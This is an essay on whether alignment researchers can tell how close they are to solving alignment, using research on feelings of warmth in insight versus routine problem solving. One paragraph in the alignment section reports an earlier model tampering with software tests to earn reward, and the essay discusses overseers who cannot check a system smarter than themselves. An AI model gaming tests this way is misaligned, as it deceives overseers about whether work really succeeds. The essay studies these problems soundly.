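# Can alignment researchers tell how close they are to a solution?

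## What "close to a solution" means for a puzzle and for alignment

People halfway through an equation can usually tell how much work is left, but people stuck on a riddle usually can't. Psychologists have studied this difference since the 1980s by asking people to rate how close the solution felt as they worked. The ratings rose steadily on routine problems but mostly did not on problems that need a sudden insight. A similar question arises in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including very capable ones, reliably pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Researchers, funders and AI companies all act on beliefs about how close this research is to a solution. Whether anyone can judge this well depends partly on what "close" and "solution" mean.

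### The equation and the riddle

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave students both insight and noninsight problems. In one algebra problem, the solver has to find a and b, given that 3a + 6b = 5 and 2a − b = 1. The solver rewrites the second equation as b = 2a − 1 and substitutes it into the first, which gives 15a − 6 = 5. So a = 11/15, and therefore b = 7/15. A solver interrupted just after the substitution can correctly say that the remaining steps are to find a and then b.

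One of the riddles concerns a gardener who must plant four trees so that each is the same distance from each of the others. Three can go at the corners of a triangle with equal sides, say ten metres long. The middle of the triangle is the only spot on the ground equally far from all three, but it is only 5.8 metres from each. How close is the gardener to a solution? Three of the four trees are in the right place, and there is nowhere to put the last one. The solution is to drop the assumption that the ground is flat and plant the fourth tree on a mound about 8.2 metres high in the middle, which puts it ten metres from each of the others.

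The equation is an incremental problem, which people solve in steps whose contribution they can see. Metcalfe and Wiebe draw on an account by Herbert Simon and colleagues, in which the solver compares the present state with the goal and picks moves that reduce the difference. The solver can then judge progress by how much difference is left. The gardener can't do this, because moving the fourth tree around the lawn changes the distances without bringing the answer any nearer.

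The riddle is an insight problem, one that people usually solve through a sudden change in how they represent it. Psychologists call this change restructuring, and *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (Wiley and Miller, 2026) describes it as a shift from an unproductive approach to a productive one. People often reach an impasse first, where they have no idea what to try next. An impasse can last from a moment to years, according to *The irreconcilability of insight*. The answer often comes with an Aha experience, a feeling of sudden understanding that can also accompany wrong solutions.

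Whether these labels fit a problem depends on who is solving it. A reader who has just studied the tetrahedron, a solid whose four corners are all equally far apart, will solve the tree-planting puzzle without reaching an impasse.

A feeling of knowing is a solver's prediction, before starting, of which problems they will solve. A feeling of warmth is their rating, while working, of how near the solution seems, as in the children's game where a searcher gets "warmer". Alignment researchers make roughly similar judgments when they choose which approach to start on and when they say an approach is nearly there.

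### Four ways of being close

A solver who says "I'm close" may mean that they will finish soon, that most of the sub-problems are done, that they are likely to succeed within a given budget, or that only one idea is missing. In everyday work these tend to be true together, so nobody needs to ask which is meant.

Another of Metcalfe and Wiebe's riddles shows how the first two can differ. Water lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover the whole lake on day 60. On which day do they cover half of it? The answer is day 59. On day 50, with five-sixths of the time gone, they cover less than a tenth of one percent. An observer who judged by the area covered would think the process had barely begun. If a project's last sub-problem takes longer than all the others together, an observer who counts solved sub-problems can just as easily think it is nearly finished.

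The chance of success is a different sort of quantity from either. If T is the time still needed, "little time remains" is a claim about T, which nobody knows for certain until the problem is solved. "Success is likely within the budget" is a claim about P(T ≤ b), the probability, on present evidence, that T is no larger than the budget b. If an approach has an even chance of working, and would work within a month if it works at all, then its chance of success is one half whether the budget is one month or ten years. It has no meaningful expected time to a solution, because in half the cases it never reaches one.

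All four meanings diverge in the history of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1986 the mathematician Andrew Wiles heard that Ken Ribet had linked the theorem to another unsolved problem, the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, so that proving the conjecture would also prove the theorem. Only one result was missing, but Wiles recalls in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that nobody had any idea how to approach it. Even when he believed he was on the right track, he thought the methods he needed might be a hundred years off. Proving the missing result took many new ideas and eight years.

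Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. That summer his colleague Nick Katz, while checking the manuscript, asked a question that exposed a serious error. Most of the argument still stood, so Wiles was nearly finished by the count of sub-problems, but a year of repairs failed. In the PBS documentary *The Proof*, Peter Sarnak compares the repairs to fitting a carpet that is too big for its room, where flattening one corner makes another pop up. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Wiles was trying to work out why his method failed when he saw that the obstacle was what he needed to rescue an approach he had dropped three years before. He had more or less given up hope of a proof when he was one idea, and almost no time, away from it.

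A problem can also be close to solved when no one can see a path to the solution. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* described the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never try it. About three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof produced with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof runs to around 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). How soon a problem is solved depends on who or what is working on it as well as on the problem itself, and mathematicians judging by their own methods had little reason to think this one was nearly solved.

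### What alignment researchers work on

Developers train a modern AI system by repeating a small automatic adjustment an enormous number of times until the system performs well, rather than writing it rule by rule. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the result "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind*. There is no blueprint that shows the system's aims. Developers reward the behaviour they can observe and then have to find out whether it carries over to situations not included in training.

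Training can go wrong in ordinary ways. Developers who want working software may reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to tamper with the tests. An early 2025 version of Claude often did this, according to Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (*Alignment is not solved*, 2026). A person who reads the code can catch the cheating, and the developers can then change the training. The worry is about systems whose work people can't check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes this as a problem of ground truth. Once a system is smarter than its overseers, its faults may be too subtle for them to notice, and without a reliable way to judge each case, they have no basis for correcting it.

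A research agenda is a programme of work on one proposed route to alignment. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, lists several. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing internally, so that they need not rely on its behaviour alone. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to extend human supervision, often with the help of other AI systems, to tasks people could not judge unaided. Others build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known fault, and test whether a proposed remedy works on them. An agenda is mature when it has produced a method that people can use and test on the systems it was meant for, so an interpretability method that works only on toy networks is still immature.

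### Three things that could count as a solution

Fermat's Last Theorem at least had an agreed finish line. Alignment has several candidates.

The most demanding kind of solution is a theory that guarantees good behaviour. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Leike, 2022) describes this as a "once-and-for-all solution" with four parts: a formal theory of what it means for a system to be aligned, an acceptable process for finding out what people value, training methods that produce full alignment, and tools to prove that a particular system has it. The proof alone would be very difficult. Leike estimates that for a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), just stating the theorem would take at least 175 gigabytes. It is also hard to define what must be proved, because human values have no exact specification to check a system against.

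A second, more modest definition of a solution is a method adequate for the next generation of models. In *Alignment is not solved* Leike argues that people don't need to directly align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it, and they can hand it the rest of the problem. Hubinger supports the plan but notes that making the automated researcher trustworthy might require solving some of the hard parts of alignment. In that case, this target would be harder to reach than it looks.

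Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also sets a bounded target, though a higher one. On his definition, people have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent agents, can safely use their main abilities, and have access to the main benefits, all without losing control to AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have. People don't have to use those benefits, and the safety doesn't have to be permanent or extend to still more powerful systems. He also separates solving the problem from avoiding it, by never building such agents, and from handling it, by building them but using them only for limited tasks such as mathematics. People could therefore be close to safety but still far from a solution.

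The third candidate is a series of fixes that keeps pace with AI capabilities. Leike's 2022 essay also describes this, as alignment research that always stays ahead of what the most capable systems can do. On this view, the work never ends, because researchers must keep renewing their lead. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) roughly concludes that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In a hypothetical case, if the rate of serious failures fell by a third each year while the damage from each one doubled, the expected damage would still grow by a third each year. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* goes further and likens talk of solving alignment to expecting a paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability".

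"We are close to solving alignment" can therefore mean many things. "One idea is missing" makes sense for a theory but is almost meaningless for a run of fixes. "Little time remains" is also almost meaningless for a run of fixes, unless it refers to the time before the margin runs out. "Most sub-problems are done" suits a method for the next generation of models, but it is informative only if the remaining sub-problems resemble the finished ones. Researchers also disagree about whether alignment is more like the equation or the riddle.

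### Who needs to know

How a funder should spend another million dollars depends partly on what work remains in a research agenda. If the remaining tasks are known, more engineers will probably help finish them sooner. If progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet, a larger team doing the same work may change little, and funding several different approaches might do more good.

Researchers' answers to this question can affect their careers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough, partly because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Hubinger agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned but draws the opposite conclusion about what to do, because he thinks developers have yet to meet the hardest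 parts. Both are looking at much the same record, but they disagree about whether success on models that people can still check is strong evidence about models that they can't.

The people in companies and governments who decide how fast AI should advance also need to judge how close a solution is. Pachocki argues that confidence in safety has to limit how quickly developers scale up their systems, and he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Developers could meet that standard without a finished theory, but they would need methods good enough for the systems about to be built, and some way of knowing that the methods are good enough before the next systems arrive. Developers will move too fast if they mistake a good record on today's models for readiness, but if they wait for a proof they may give up benefits,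 including better AI for defending against other people's AI. Pachocki considers that defensive use the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

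## The original experiments on sensing a solution's approach

In 1981 the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba argued that there was no evidence for insight as a special way of solving problems. They had given people the supposedly crucial clue to some classic puzzles, and it did not reliably lead to the solution. Janet Metcalfe and Wiebe later agreed that the evidence was missing at the time. Metcalfe looked for it in people's beliefs about their own progress. If the answer to a riddle comes suddenly, solvers should not be able to tell beforehand that they are close to it.

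### Two studies from 1986

Metcalfe's first study, *Feeling of Knowing in Memory and Problem Solving*, examined predictions people make before they start. Participants ranked a set of insight problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them. They also ranked trivia questions they couldn't answer on the spot, such as what H. G. Wells called the villainous people who live underground in *The Time Machine*, by how likely they thought they were to remember the answers on a later test.

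People's predictions on the trivia were fairly good. Someone who can't recall "Morlocks" may still know that they have read the book. On the insight problems, their predictions were no better than chance, and they overestimated themselves more than on the trivia.

Metcalfe and Wiebe point out a gap in this comparison. Remembering a fact is a different task from solving a problem, so people may be bad at predicting their success on all problems, not just insight problems. Testing this required comparing insight problems with routine ones.

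In the second study, *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error*, participants wrote down a number every 10 seconds as they worked, from 0 for cold to 10 for certain that they had the solution. Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, add that the interval was 15 seconds in a second experiment. On 78% of the problems and anagrams that people solved correctly, the ratings rose by no more than one point over the whole time spent solving.

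Ratings rose more gradually before wrong answers than before right ones, and an answer was more likely to be wrong when the rating just before it was high. So the ratings did carry some information about these problems, but a high rating was a sign of error rather than progress.

Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, suggest that people felt warmer on the way to a mistake because they were talking themselves into it. The early experiments required solvers to be fully confident of an answer before giving it. In the water-lily riddle, for example, some people conclude that the lake is half covered on day 30, as Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) note in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*. A solver who has thought of day 30 but isn't sure of it must first persuade themselves that it is good enough, which psychologists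 call satisficing, and their ratings go up as they do so. The right answer needs much less persuasion, because anyone who thinks of day 59 can check it by doubling once.

If this is right, warmth may rise slowly just because the solver is getting used to an answer. Hedne and colleagues add that the same process may explain some of the gradual rise that Metcalfe and Wiebe found on routine problems in 1987. That would weaken the usual reading of those results, that warmth rises because solvers can see themselves getting closer.

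### Where a sense of nearness could come from

The usual reading rests on a theory from the early days of artificial intelligence. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would explain how people solve problems and predict the "incidental phenomena" that accompany problem solving. A feeling of getting warmer is one such phenomenon. Metcalfe and Wiebe took their account of it from *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (Newell and Simon, 1959), a RAND Corporation report reprinted in a 1979 collection of Simon's work.

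The theory starts from the fact that most problems allow too many sequences of moves for anyone to try them all, so a solver needs some way to choose. In means-ends analysis, the solver picks moves that reduce the difference from the goal.

One of the routine problems in the 1987 experiments shows how this works. The solver has unlimited water and containers that hold 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces, and has to end up with exactly 77 ounces. Filling the largest container gives 86 ounces too many. Pouring off 25 ounces three times reduces the excess to 61, then 36, then 11 ounces, and filling the 11-ounce container from it removes the rest.

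At every step the solver had to know the size of the excess to choose the next pour. If an experimenter interrupts and asks how near the solution is, the solver can report that number. Step-by-step search therefore gives a usable sense of nearness, because choosing each step requires measuring the distance to the goal.

The measure can be more complex than that. In the Tower of Hanoi, another of the routine problems, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Small discs sometimes have to move away from their final peg to free a larger one, so a solver who just counts the discs in the right place will be misled. But someone who has broken the task into parts (free the largest disc, move it, rebuild the stack on top) can still tell which parts are left.

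Another riddle from the same experiments asks how a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs to reach the ground safely. He divides the rope in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. A solver who pictures him cutting across the rope makes no progress, because tying the pieces back together can't make it longer than it was. The answer is that he divides it lengthwise, by unravelling it. Solvers get no closer to the answer until they think of this, and then they have almost solved the riddle. On the theory, warmth should therefore stay flat and then jump.

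The theory also suggests that solvers can feel they are getting warmer while working toward a wrong answer. Suppose a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He paid out $140 and took in $160, so he made $20. A solver might instead reason that he made $10, lost $10 by buying the horse back at a higher price, and then made another $10, for a total profit of $10. Each step seems to bring the answer closer, so the solver could reasonably report rising warmth throughout, but would be judging how close they were to finishing the wrong calculation.

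### The 1987 experiments

Metcalfe and Wiebe tested the theory by having the same people rate their warmth on both kinds of problem. In the first experiment, 26 volunteers each got ten problems on cards, in random order. Five were routine problems, including the water containers and the Tower of Hanoi, and five were insight problems, including the rope, the lilies and the gardener's four trees.

For each problem, participants had a sheet with 40 lines, each 3 centimetres long, running from "cold" on the left to "hot" on the right. Every 15 seconds the experimenter made a click, and the participant put a slash through the next line to show how near the solution felt. The first slash had to go at the far left. Metcalfe and Wiebe preferred slashes to written numbers because slashes demanded less attention and seemed to disturb the work less.

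The second experiment used 73 psychology students and replaced the multi-step puzzles with high-school algebra, such as factoring x² + 6x + 9. Algebra is closer to the problems people meet in daily life, and Simon and his colleagues had expected means-ends search to work on it. The experiment also had more insight problems, one of which was to put 27 animals in four pens so that every pen holds an odd number. Four odd numbers always add up to an even number, so this is impossible with separate pens, and the solver has to think of putting one pen inside another.

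Before starting on a set, participants looked through the cards, and the experimenter removed any problem they already knew or solved at once. Participants ranked the remaining five by how likely they thought they were to solve each within four minutes, and then gave a probability of success for each one. They then started work, again marking a line every 15 seconds.

The warmth analyses excluded many people. A person who solved none of the problems of one kind, or solved them all immediately, gave no warmth ratings to compare. This left 19 of the 26 people in the first experiment. In the second, the analysis required at least one correct insight problem and one correct algebra problem, each with three or more ratings, and only 39 of the 73 students qualified. Laukkonen and Tangen attribute much of the loss to the three-rating rule, since people solve many problems too quickly to make three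 ratings. The results therefore describe people with middling success on problems that took them a while.

### How much more warmth rose on routine problems

For each correctly solved problem, Metcalfe and Wiebe measured how far warmth had risen between the first rating and the last one before the answer. They used two measures because they couldn't decide which was better. One was the total rise, and the other was the angle of the rise down the sheet, which is higher if the same rise takes less time. If two people both get to the middle of the line, one in a minute and the other in two, their total rise is the same, but the faster one has the higher angle.

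They then calculated a gamma correlation for each person. Gamma is a way of asking how often two orderings agree. Suppose a participant solves two routine problems, on which warmth rises by 18 and 9 millimetres, and two insight problems, on which it rises by 12 and 3. There are four ways to pair a routine problem with an insight problem:

| Routine problem | Insight problem | Larger rise on the routine problem? |
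|---|---|---|
| 18 mm | 12 mm | Yes |
| 18 mm | 3 mm | Yes |
| 9 mm | 12 mm | No |
| 9 mm | 3 mm | Yes |

Three pairs go the expected way and one goes against it. Gamma, which excludes ties, is the difference between these two counts divided by their total, (3 − 1)/4 = .5. It would be 1 if every pair went the expected way, 0 if they split evenly and −1 if every pair went the other way.

In the first experiment, the average gamma was .26 for the angle and .23 for the total rise. In the second, the averages were .35 and .32. A gamma of .26 means that warmth rose more on the routine problem in 63% of pairs, and a gamma of .35 means that it did in 67.5%. So even in the second experiment, someone who saw two warmth records and guessed that the steeper one came from the algebra problem would be wrong about a third of the time.

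The first experiment is also statistically weak. With 19 people, a result needs a t of at least 2.10 to pass the usual 5% test, which allows for a difference in either direction. A one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, lowers the threshold to 1.73. Using one is defensible because Metcalfe and Wiebe had predicted the direction. The result for the angle (t = 2.02) passes only the one-tailed test. The result for the total rise (t = 1.63, one-tailed p about .06) passes neither, although they describe it as significant. The second experiment's results are stronger, with t = 3.10 and 2.56 against a two-tailed threshold of about 2.03.

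Individuals also varied a lot around these averages. In the second experiment, the reported figures imply that individual gammas had a standard deviation of about .7 around the mean of .35. That spread is too wide for every gamma to have been zero or above, so for some people warmth must have risen more on the insight problems. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a person who solved only one problem of each kind has a single pair to compare and can score only 1 or −1.

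Metcalfe and Wiebe also plotted the ratings from the last minute before a correct answer. The ratings moved gradually towards the hot end on algebra problems but very little on insight problems. Some later experiments, including the magic-trick study by Hedne and colleagues, did not find this difference.

The warmth comparisons include only problems that people got right, so a solver who feels warm can't use them alone to judge how likely a correct answer is. The solver would also need to know how often people felt just as warm and then got the problem wrong or ran out of time.

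### Predicting one's own success

Metcalfe and Wiebe could use the predictions that 48 of the 73 students made before starting. They dropped 21 students who had solved no algebra problems or no insight problems, and four who had solved all the algebra problems, because the analysis compared each student's solved problems with their unsolved ones of the same type.

Gamma here measures whether people had ranked the problems they went on to solve above the ones they missed. On algebra it averaged .40, so in pairs of one solved and one missed problem, the solved one ranked higher 70% of the time. On insight problems it was .08, or 54% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The first 1986 study had left open whether people predict their success poorly on all kinds of problem. These results show that they can do so at least moderately well on some kinds.

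The result does not rule out a weak ability to predict success on insight problems. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −.12 to .28 around the .08. When Metcalfe and Wiebe used people's stated probabilities instead of their rankings, the insight figure was .15, still not reliably above zero, while the algebra figure stayed at .40. With probabilities, the difference between the two kinds of problem is right at the threshold of significance on a one-tailed test.

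People also overestimated how many problems they would solve. On average, they expected to solve 59% of the five insight problems but solved 34%, and they expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solved 55%. The true gaps may have been larger, since the analysis left out the 21 students who solved no problems in at least one of the sets.

The gap is 25 percentage points for insight problems and 18 for algebra, a difference Metcalfe and Wiebe call "fairly weak". It is significant only on a one-tailed test, and because people also did better on algebra overall, it could disappear on a different scale of measurement.

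### Other people's results were a better guide

The paper's least known result is probably its most useful. Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the problems by how many participants had solved each one, then checked how well this ranking predicted which problems a given person would solve.

| What predicted a person's success | Insight problems | Algebra problems |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ranking | .08 (54% of pairs) | .40 (70%) |
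| The group's success rate on each problem | .77 (about 89%) | .60 (80%) |

When a student has solved one of two riddles and missed the other, the student's own prediction is hardly better than a coin toss at identifying which one they solved. Choosing the riddle that more of the group solved is right almost nine times in ten, although the group's solve rates contain next to no information about that particular student.

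The idea for the comparison came from research on memory. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) asked undergraduates general-information questions and then had them judge whether they knew the answers. They wanted to know whether people have "privileged access" to their own minds, meaning that they know something about them that an outsider with group averages would miss. According to Metcalfe and Wiebe, the group data predicted performance better than people's own judgments in that study too. They write that the idea of privileged access was "overwhelmingly wrong" in their own experiment.

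The success rates also rule out one explanation for the .08, which is that the riddles had no shared order of difficulty to predict, either because they were all about equally hard or because different people found different ones hard. The .77 means that there was an order and that it was much the same from person to person, but the students couldn't see it from the cards. One plausible reason is that a riddle is hard because it leads people to make a false assumption without noticing. They can't tell that they are about to go wrong, but the success rate reflects the failures of everyone else who made the same assumption.

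Both figures for the group are somewhat too high, because the success rates included the person being predicted. Metcalfe and Wiebe acknowledge this and put each person's contribution at 2.1%, or one part in 48. It was probably larger, because each student worked on only five of the 12 insight problems and five of the 20 algebra problems. On average, about 20 of the 48 students tried each insight problem and about 12 tried each algebra problem, so one person's share was closer to 5% for insight problems and 8% for algebra problems.

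Even if every problem had been equally hard, so that the success rates differed only by luck, the problems a student had solved would tend to have slightly higher rates, because that student's successes were included in them. On a rough calculation, this alone would produce a gamma of about .3 for insight problems and nearly .4 for algebra. The effect is smaller where problems differ in difficulty. It could explain most of the advantage of .60 over .40 on algebra, but the advantage of .77 over .08 on insight problems is much too big for that.

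The comparison was also between a person's guesses and other people's results. It doesn't show that other people would have guessed any better, and a stranger looking at the same cards might have been misled in the same way. The helpful information was a record of what had happened when people tried. Forecasters call such a record a base rate, and it exists only if enough people have already attempted the same problem or a similar enough one.

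## Later tests of the finding and the trouble with defining insight

The 1987 experiments compared riddles with algebra and other routine problems. Hedne and colleagues list ways the two kinds of problem differ besides the need for insight, including difficulty, how engaging the task is, the number of steps, and how much prior knowledge helps. Any of these could affect warmth ratings. Later researchers have therefore often used one type of puzzle and asked people after each answer whether it came with an Aha experience. If insight makes it hard to sense that an answer is near, warmth ratings should stay flat before the Aha answers and climb before the others.

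### The same kind of puzzle, with and without an Aha

Hedne and colleagues asked 51 students in Norway to work out how a magician did 32 tricks, such as turning a silk handkerchief into an egg. The students could watch a fifteen-second video of each trick up to three times. They rated their warmth along the way on a coloured bar, which the researchers scored from 1 to 100. An answer counted as an Aha if it seemed to appear "out of nowhere" and the student couldn't explain all the reasoning behind it.

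Students reported an Aha for 29% of the 971 usable answers. Most answers came too quickly to give a warmth curve, leaving curves for 50 answers with an Aha and 162 without. Warmth rose by an average of 2.9 points before the Aha answers and 0.3 points before the others. The reported figures are consistent with a true difference of about −4 to +9 points, so it could easily be zero and is unlikely to be large.

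The 1987 contrast therefore failed to replicate, because students' warmth ratings hardly changed before either kind of answer. Students still didn't feel an insight coming, but the steady climb before reasoned-out answers was missing, possibly because a magic trick has few visible steps for a solver to count.

Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, did find a difference. They gave 36 adults 90 German word riddles each. To solve a riddle, people had to find a word that forms a compound with each of three given words. For "power", "shoe" and "radish", the answer is "horse". People had 30 seconds per riddle and rated their warmth from 0 to 4 every five or six seconds.

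Over the last three ratings before a correct answer, warmth rose by 2.59 points if the answer came with an Aha and by 1.43 if it didn't. The difference is large but based on few riddles, because people solved most of them too quickly to make three ratings. The warmth curves for answers with and without an Aha differed for riddles that took three or five rounds of ratings but overlapped for those that took four. The researchers had too little data to test these curves statistically.

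Kizilirmak and colleagues see their result as in line with the 1987 finding, and it partly is, since ratings for the Aha answers started colder and then jumped. But Metcalfe and Wiebe had measured the total rise before the answer and expected it to be smaller for insight, while Kizilirmak and colleagues found it was larger. The difference is probably due to how often ratings were taken. When ratings are 15 seconds apart, as in 1987, a jump in the last few seconds usually comes after the final rating, but ratings every five or six seconds can capture it.

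Some people may also have found the answer just before their last rating but not yet pressed the key, so Hedne and colleagues left that rating out. When they included it, warmth rose by 12 or 13 points before both kinds of answer. In the word riddles, too, most of the extra warmth appeared within ten seconds of the answer, and some of it may have come from people who had already solved the riddle.

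The two experiments may disagree partly because their definitions of an Aha differed. Kizilirmak and colleagues told participants that an Aha was sudden, certain, easy to understand and pleasant. Those participants reported one for 73% of all answers, right or wrong, compared with 29% in the magic-trick experiment.

The comparison between riddles and routine problems has held up better. *The Eureka Heuristic*, by Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, draws on an experiment in which 60 people held a device that measures grip strength. They squeezed it harder as they felt closer to an answer, and gave it a hard squeeze at the moment of an Aha. Their grip tightened more before answers to step-by-step problems than before answers to riddles. On riddles and word puzzles, a steeper increase in grip was associated with wrong answers, much as rising warmth had been in 1986. The experiment still compares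 different problems, so it doesn't answer the objection about difficulty and number of steps.

### Two measures that often disagree

If a sudden jump in warmth and a reported Aha are signs of the same event, they should occur on the same solutions. Laukkonen and Tangen tested this by giving 80 students 20 verbal insight problems. The students had a minute for each problem and rated their warmth every ten seconds. After each problem, they also reported whether they had experienced an insight. Laukkonen and Tangen counted a solution as sudden if warmth had not risen between the first rating and the last. Only 180 of the 631 correct solutions had the two or more ratings needed for the comparison.

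Students who had many sudden solutions by one measure also tended to have many by the other (r = .61). These are totals, however, so a student who solved more problems would tend to score higher on both. When Laukkonen and Tangen compared the measures problem by problem, the correlation was only .08, which is not reliably different from zero. They also give this breakdown:

| Warmth before the answer | Student reported an insight | Student did not |
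|---|---|---|
| Did not rise | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| Rose | 50.8% | 49.2% |

The table shows more agreement than the correlation does. Its percentages correspond to a correlation of roughly .2 to .25, unless one row contains far fewer solutions than the other. A correlation of that size would be statistically reliable with 180 solutions. The insight question had a middle option for guesses and unclear cases, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Agreement is weak by either measure, since half of the solutions that people seemed to anticipate still felt like insights.

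Laukkonen and Tangen explain those cases by suggesting that a student can feel steady progress with a wrong idea, then drop it and suddenly see the answer, so the warmth ratings climb all the way to a solution the student did not expect. The two conclude that rising warmth can't rule out an insight, and that researchers who want to detect insights should ask people directly. Warmth ratings can also make people seem better at sensing an approaching solution than they are, because the ratings can rise while the solver is pursuing a wrong idea.

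Weisberg had made a similar criticism of the warmth method in 1992. He argued that an insight problem suggests a wrong path from the start, as the horse-trading problem does, so solvers' ratings probably reflect how close they feel to a wrong answer. That would make the ratings poor evidence for a special process of sudden illumination. Hedne and colleagues concede other weaknesses in the original method but do not address Weisberg's argument. If he is right, the case for insight as a separate mental process is weaker, but people still can't use their feelings of warmth to tell how close they are to the right answer.

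### A definition that could settle the question in advance

Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by the pattern they had found, in which warmth does not climb gradually before the solution. Suppose someone solves the tree-planting puzzle and their warmth rises steadily. That should count as evidence against the claim that people can't feel an insight coming, but under the proposed definition it only shows that this person didn't have an insight. The claim becomes true by definition, so no experiment could contradict it.

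The 1987 experiments avoid this trap because Metcalfe and Wiebe sorted the problems before anyone rated them. They mostly relied on what earlier authors had called insight problems, so warmth ratings could still have risen steadily on the riddles. But the sorting was not completely independent of the result. They admit their criterion "was not well defined", and they felt free to drop riddles that participants in earlier experiments had called "grind-out-the-solution" problems. Dropping those riddles made flat warmth ratings more likely.

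Sorting by problem can also hide a real difference. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau point out in *Insight with stumpers* (2022) that early researchers assumed anyone who solved an insight problem must have used insight. Wiley and Miller cite a study in which people reported an Aha for only about half of their correct solutions to classic insight puzzles. If many of the riddle solutions in Metcalfe and Wiebe's 1987 study also came without insight, the true difference between insight and step-by-step solving could be larger than the one they measured.

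The alternative is to sort solutions by asking people about each one, but this brings back some of the circularity. Kizilirmak and colleagues told participants that an Aha is sudden, then asked about it seconds after the warmth ratings. Someone who remembers going from cold to hot has a good reason to answer yes, so the two measures could agree partly because both reflect the same memory. Defining an Aha as sudden doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Hedne and colleagues defined it largely that way and still found no link with warmth.

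A better test would use a record of how the solver saw the problem, one that doesn't depend on how the solution felt. Asking people whether they got stuck is not enough. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* (2026) cites growing evidence that people report fewer impasses than their behaviour indicates.

### An Aha without restructuring

Much of the confusion comes from treating three things as one: sensing that a solution is near, feeling sure of it once it is found, and restructuring the problem. The gardener who thinks of the mound immediately may be sure of the answer without having restructured anything. Another gardener might struggle for an hour, give up the assumption of flat ground, and then confidently build the mound five metres high, having restructured the problem but reached the wrong answer.

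Wiley and Miller tested whether an Aha moment is a sign of restructuring. They gave 377 students four puzzles that usually lead people into a wrong approach. In one, ten coins form a triangle that points up, and the solver has to make it point down by moving three of them. The answer is to move the three corner coins, but people often move the top three to the bottom. The students wrote down the first move they thought of, worked for up to three minutes, and then rated from 1 to 5 how much their solution felt like an Aha moment.

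Students whose first move was already right gave the highest Aha ratings. If Aha experiences come from restructuring, the highest ratings should have come from students who started wrong and then found the answer. On the two puzzles where students corrected a sum made of matchsticks, those who recovered from a wrong start gave Aha ratings no higher than those who never got the answer.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few recoveries, with only 12 on the coin puzzle. Wiley and Miller also acknowledge that a student might have restructured a puzzle before writing anything down. They did not define an Aha for the students, so some students may have been rating how pleased they were. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat an Aha as proof that someone has restructured a problem.

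The feeling of insight may have separate parts. *Between automatic and control processes* (2022) found that the relationships between the words in a word puzzle predicted how sudden an answer felt, even after controlling for whether it was correct, but did not predict the overall Aha in the same way. The researchers suggest that suddenness and the pleasure of an Aha may reflect different processes.

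People can even have an Aha when they are shown the answer to a problem they failed to solve. Kizilirmak and colleagues showed participants the answers to riddles they hadn't solved in time, and the participants reported an Aha for 57% of those riddles.

### How often an Aha is right

Answers that come with an Aha are usually more likely to be correct. Hedne and colleagues found that 57% of Aha answers to the magic tricks were right, compared with 37% of the others. Still, 121 of the 281 Aha answers were false insights.

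The reliability of an Aha probably depends on how easily people can check an answer before giving it. *How and When?* (2019) notes that in an earlier study of three-word riddles, only 6.3% of the answers people gave were wrong. Anyone who thinks of "horse" can test it against all three words in a few seconds. A person watching a magic trick can't check an answer this way and may think of a plausible method that isn't the one the magician used.

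An Aha can also make a wrong answer harder to give up. Hedne and colleagues followed each trick with four possible explanations, one of them correct. Students with wrong answers said they had chosen the option most like their own 63% of the time if they'd had an Aha and 51% if they hadn't. Among students with right answers, the Aha made almost no difference.

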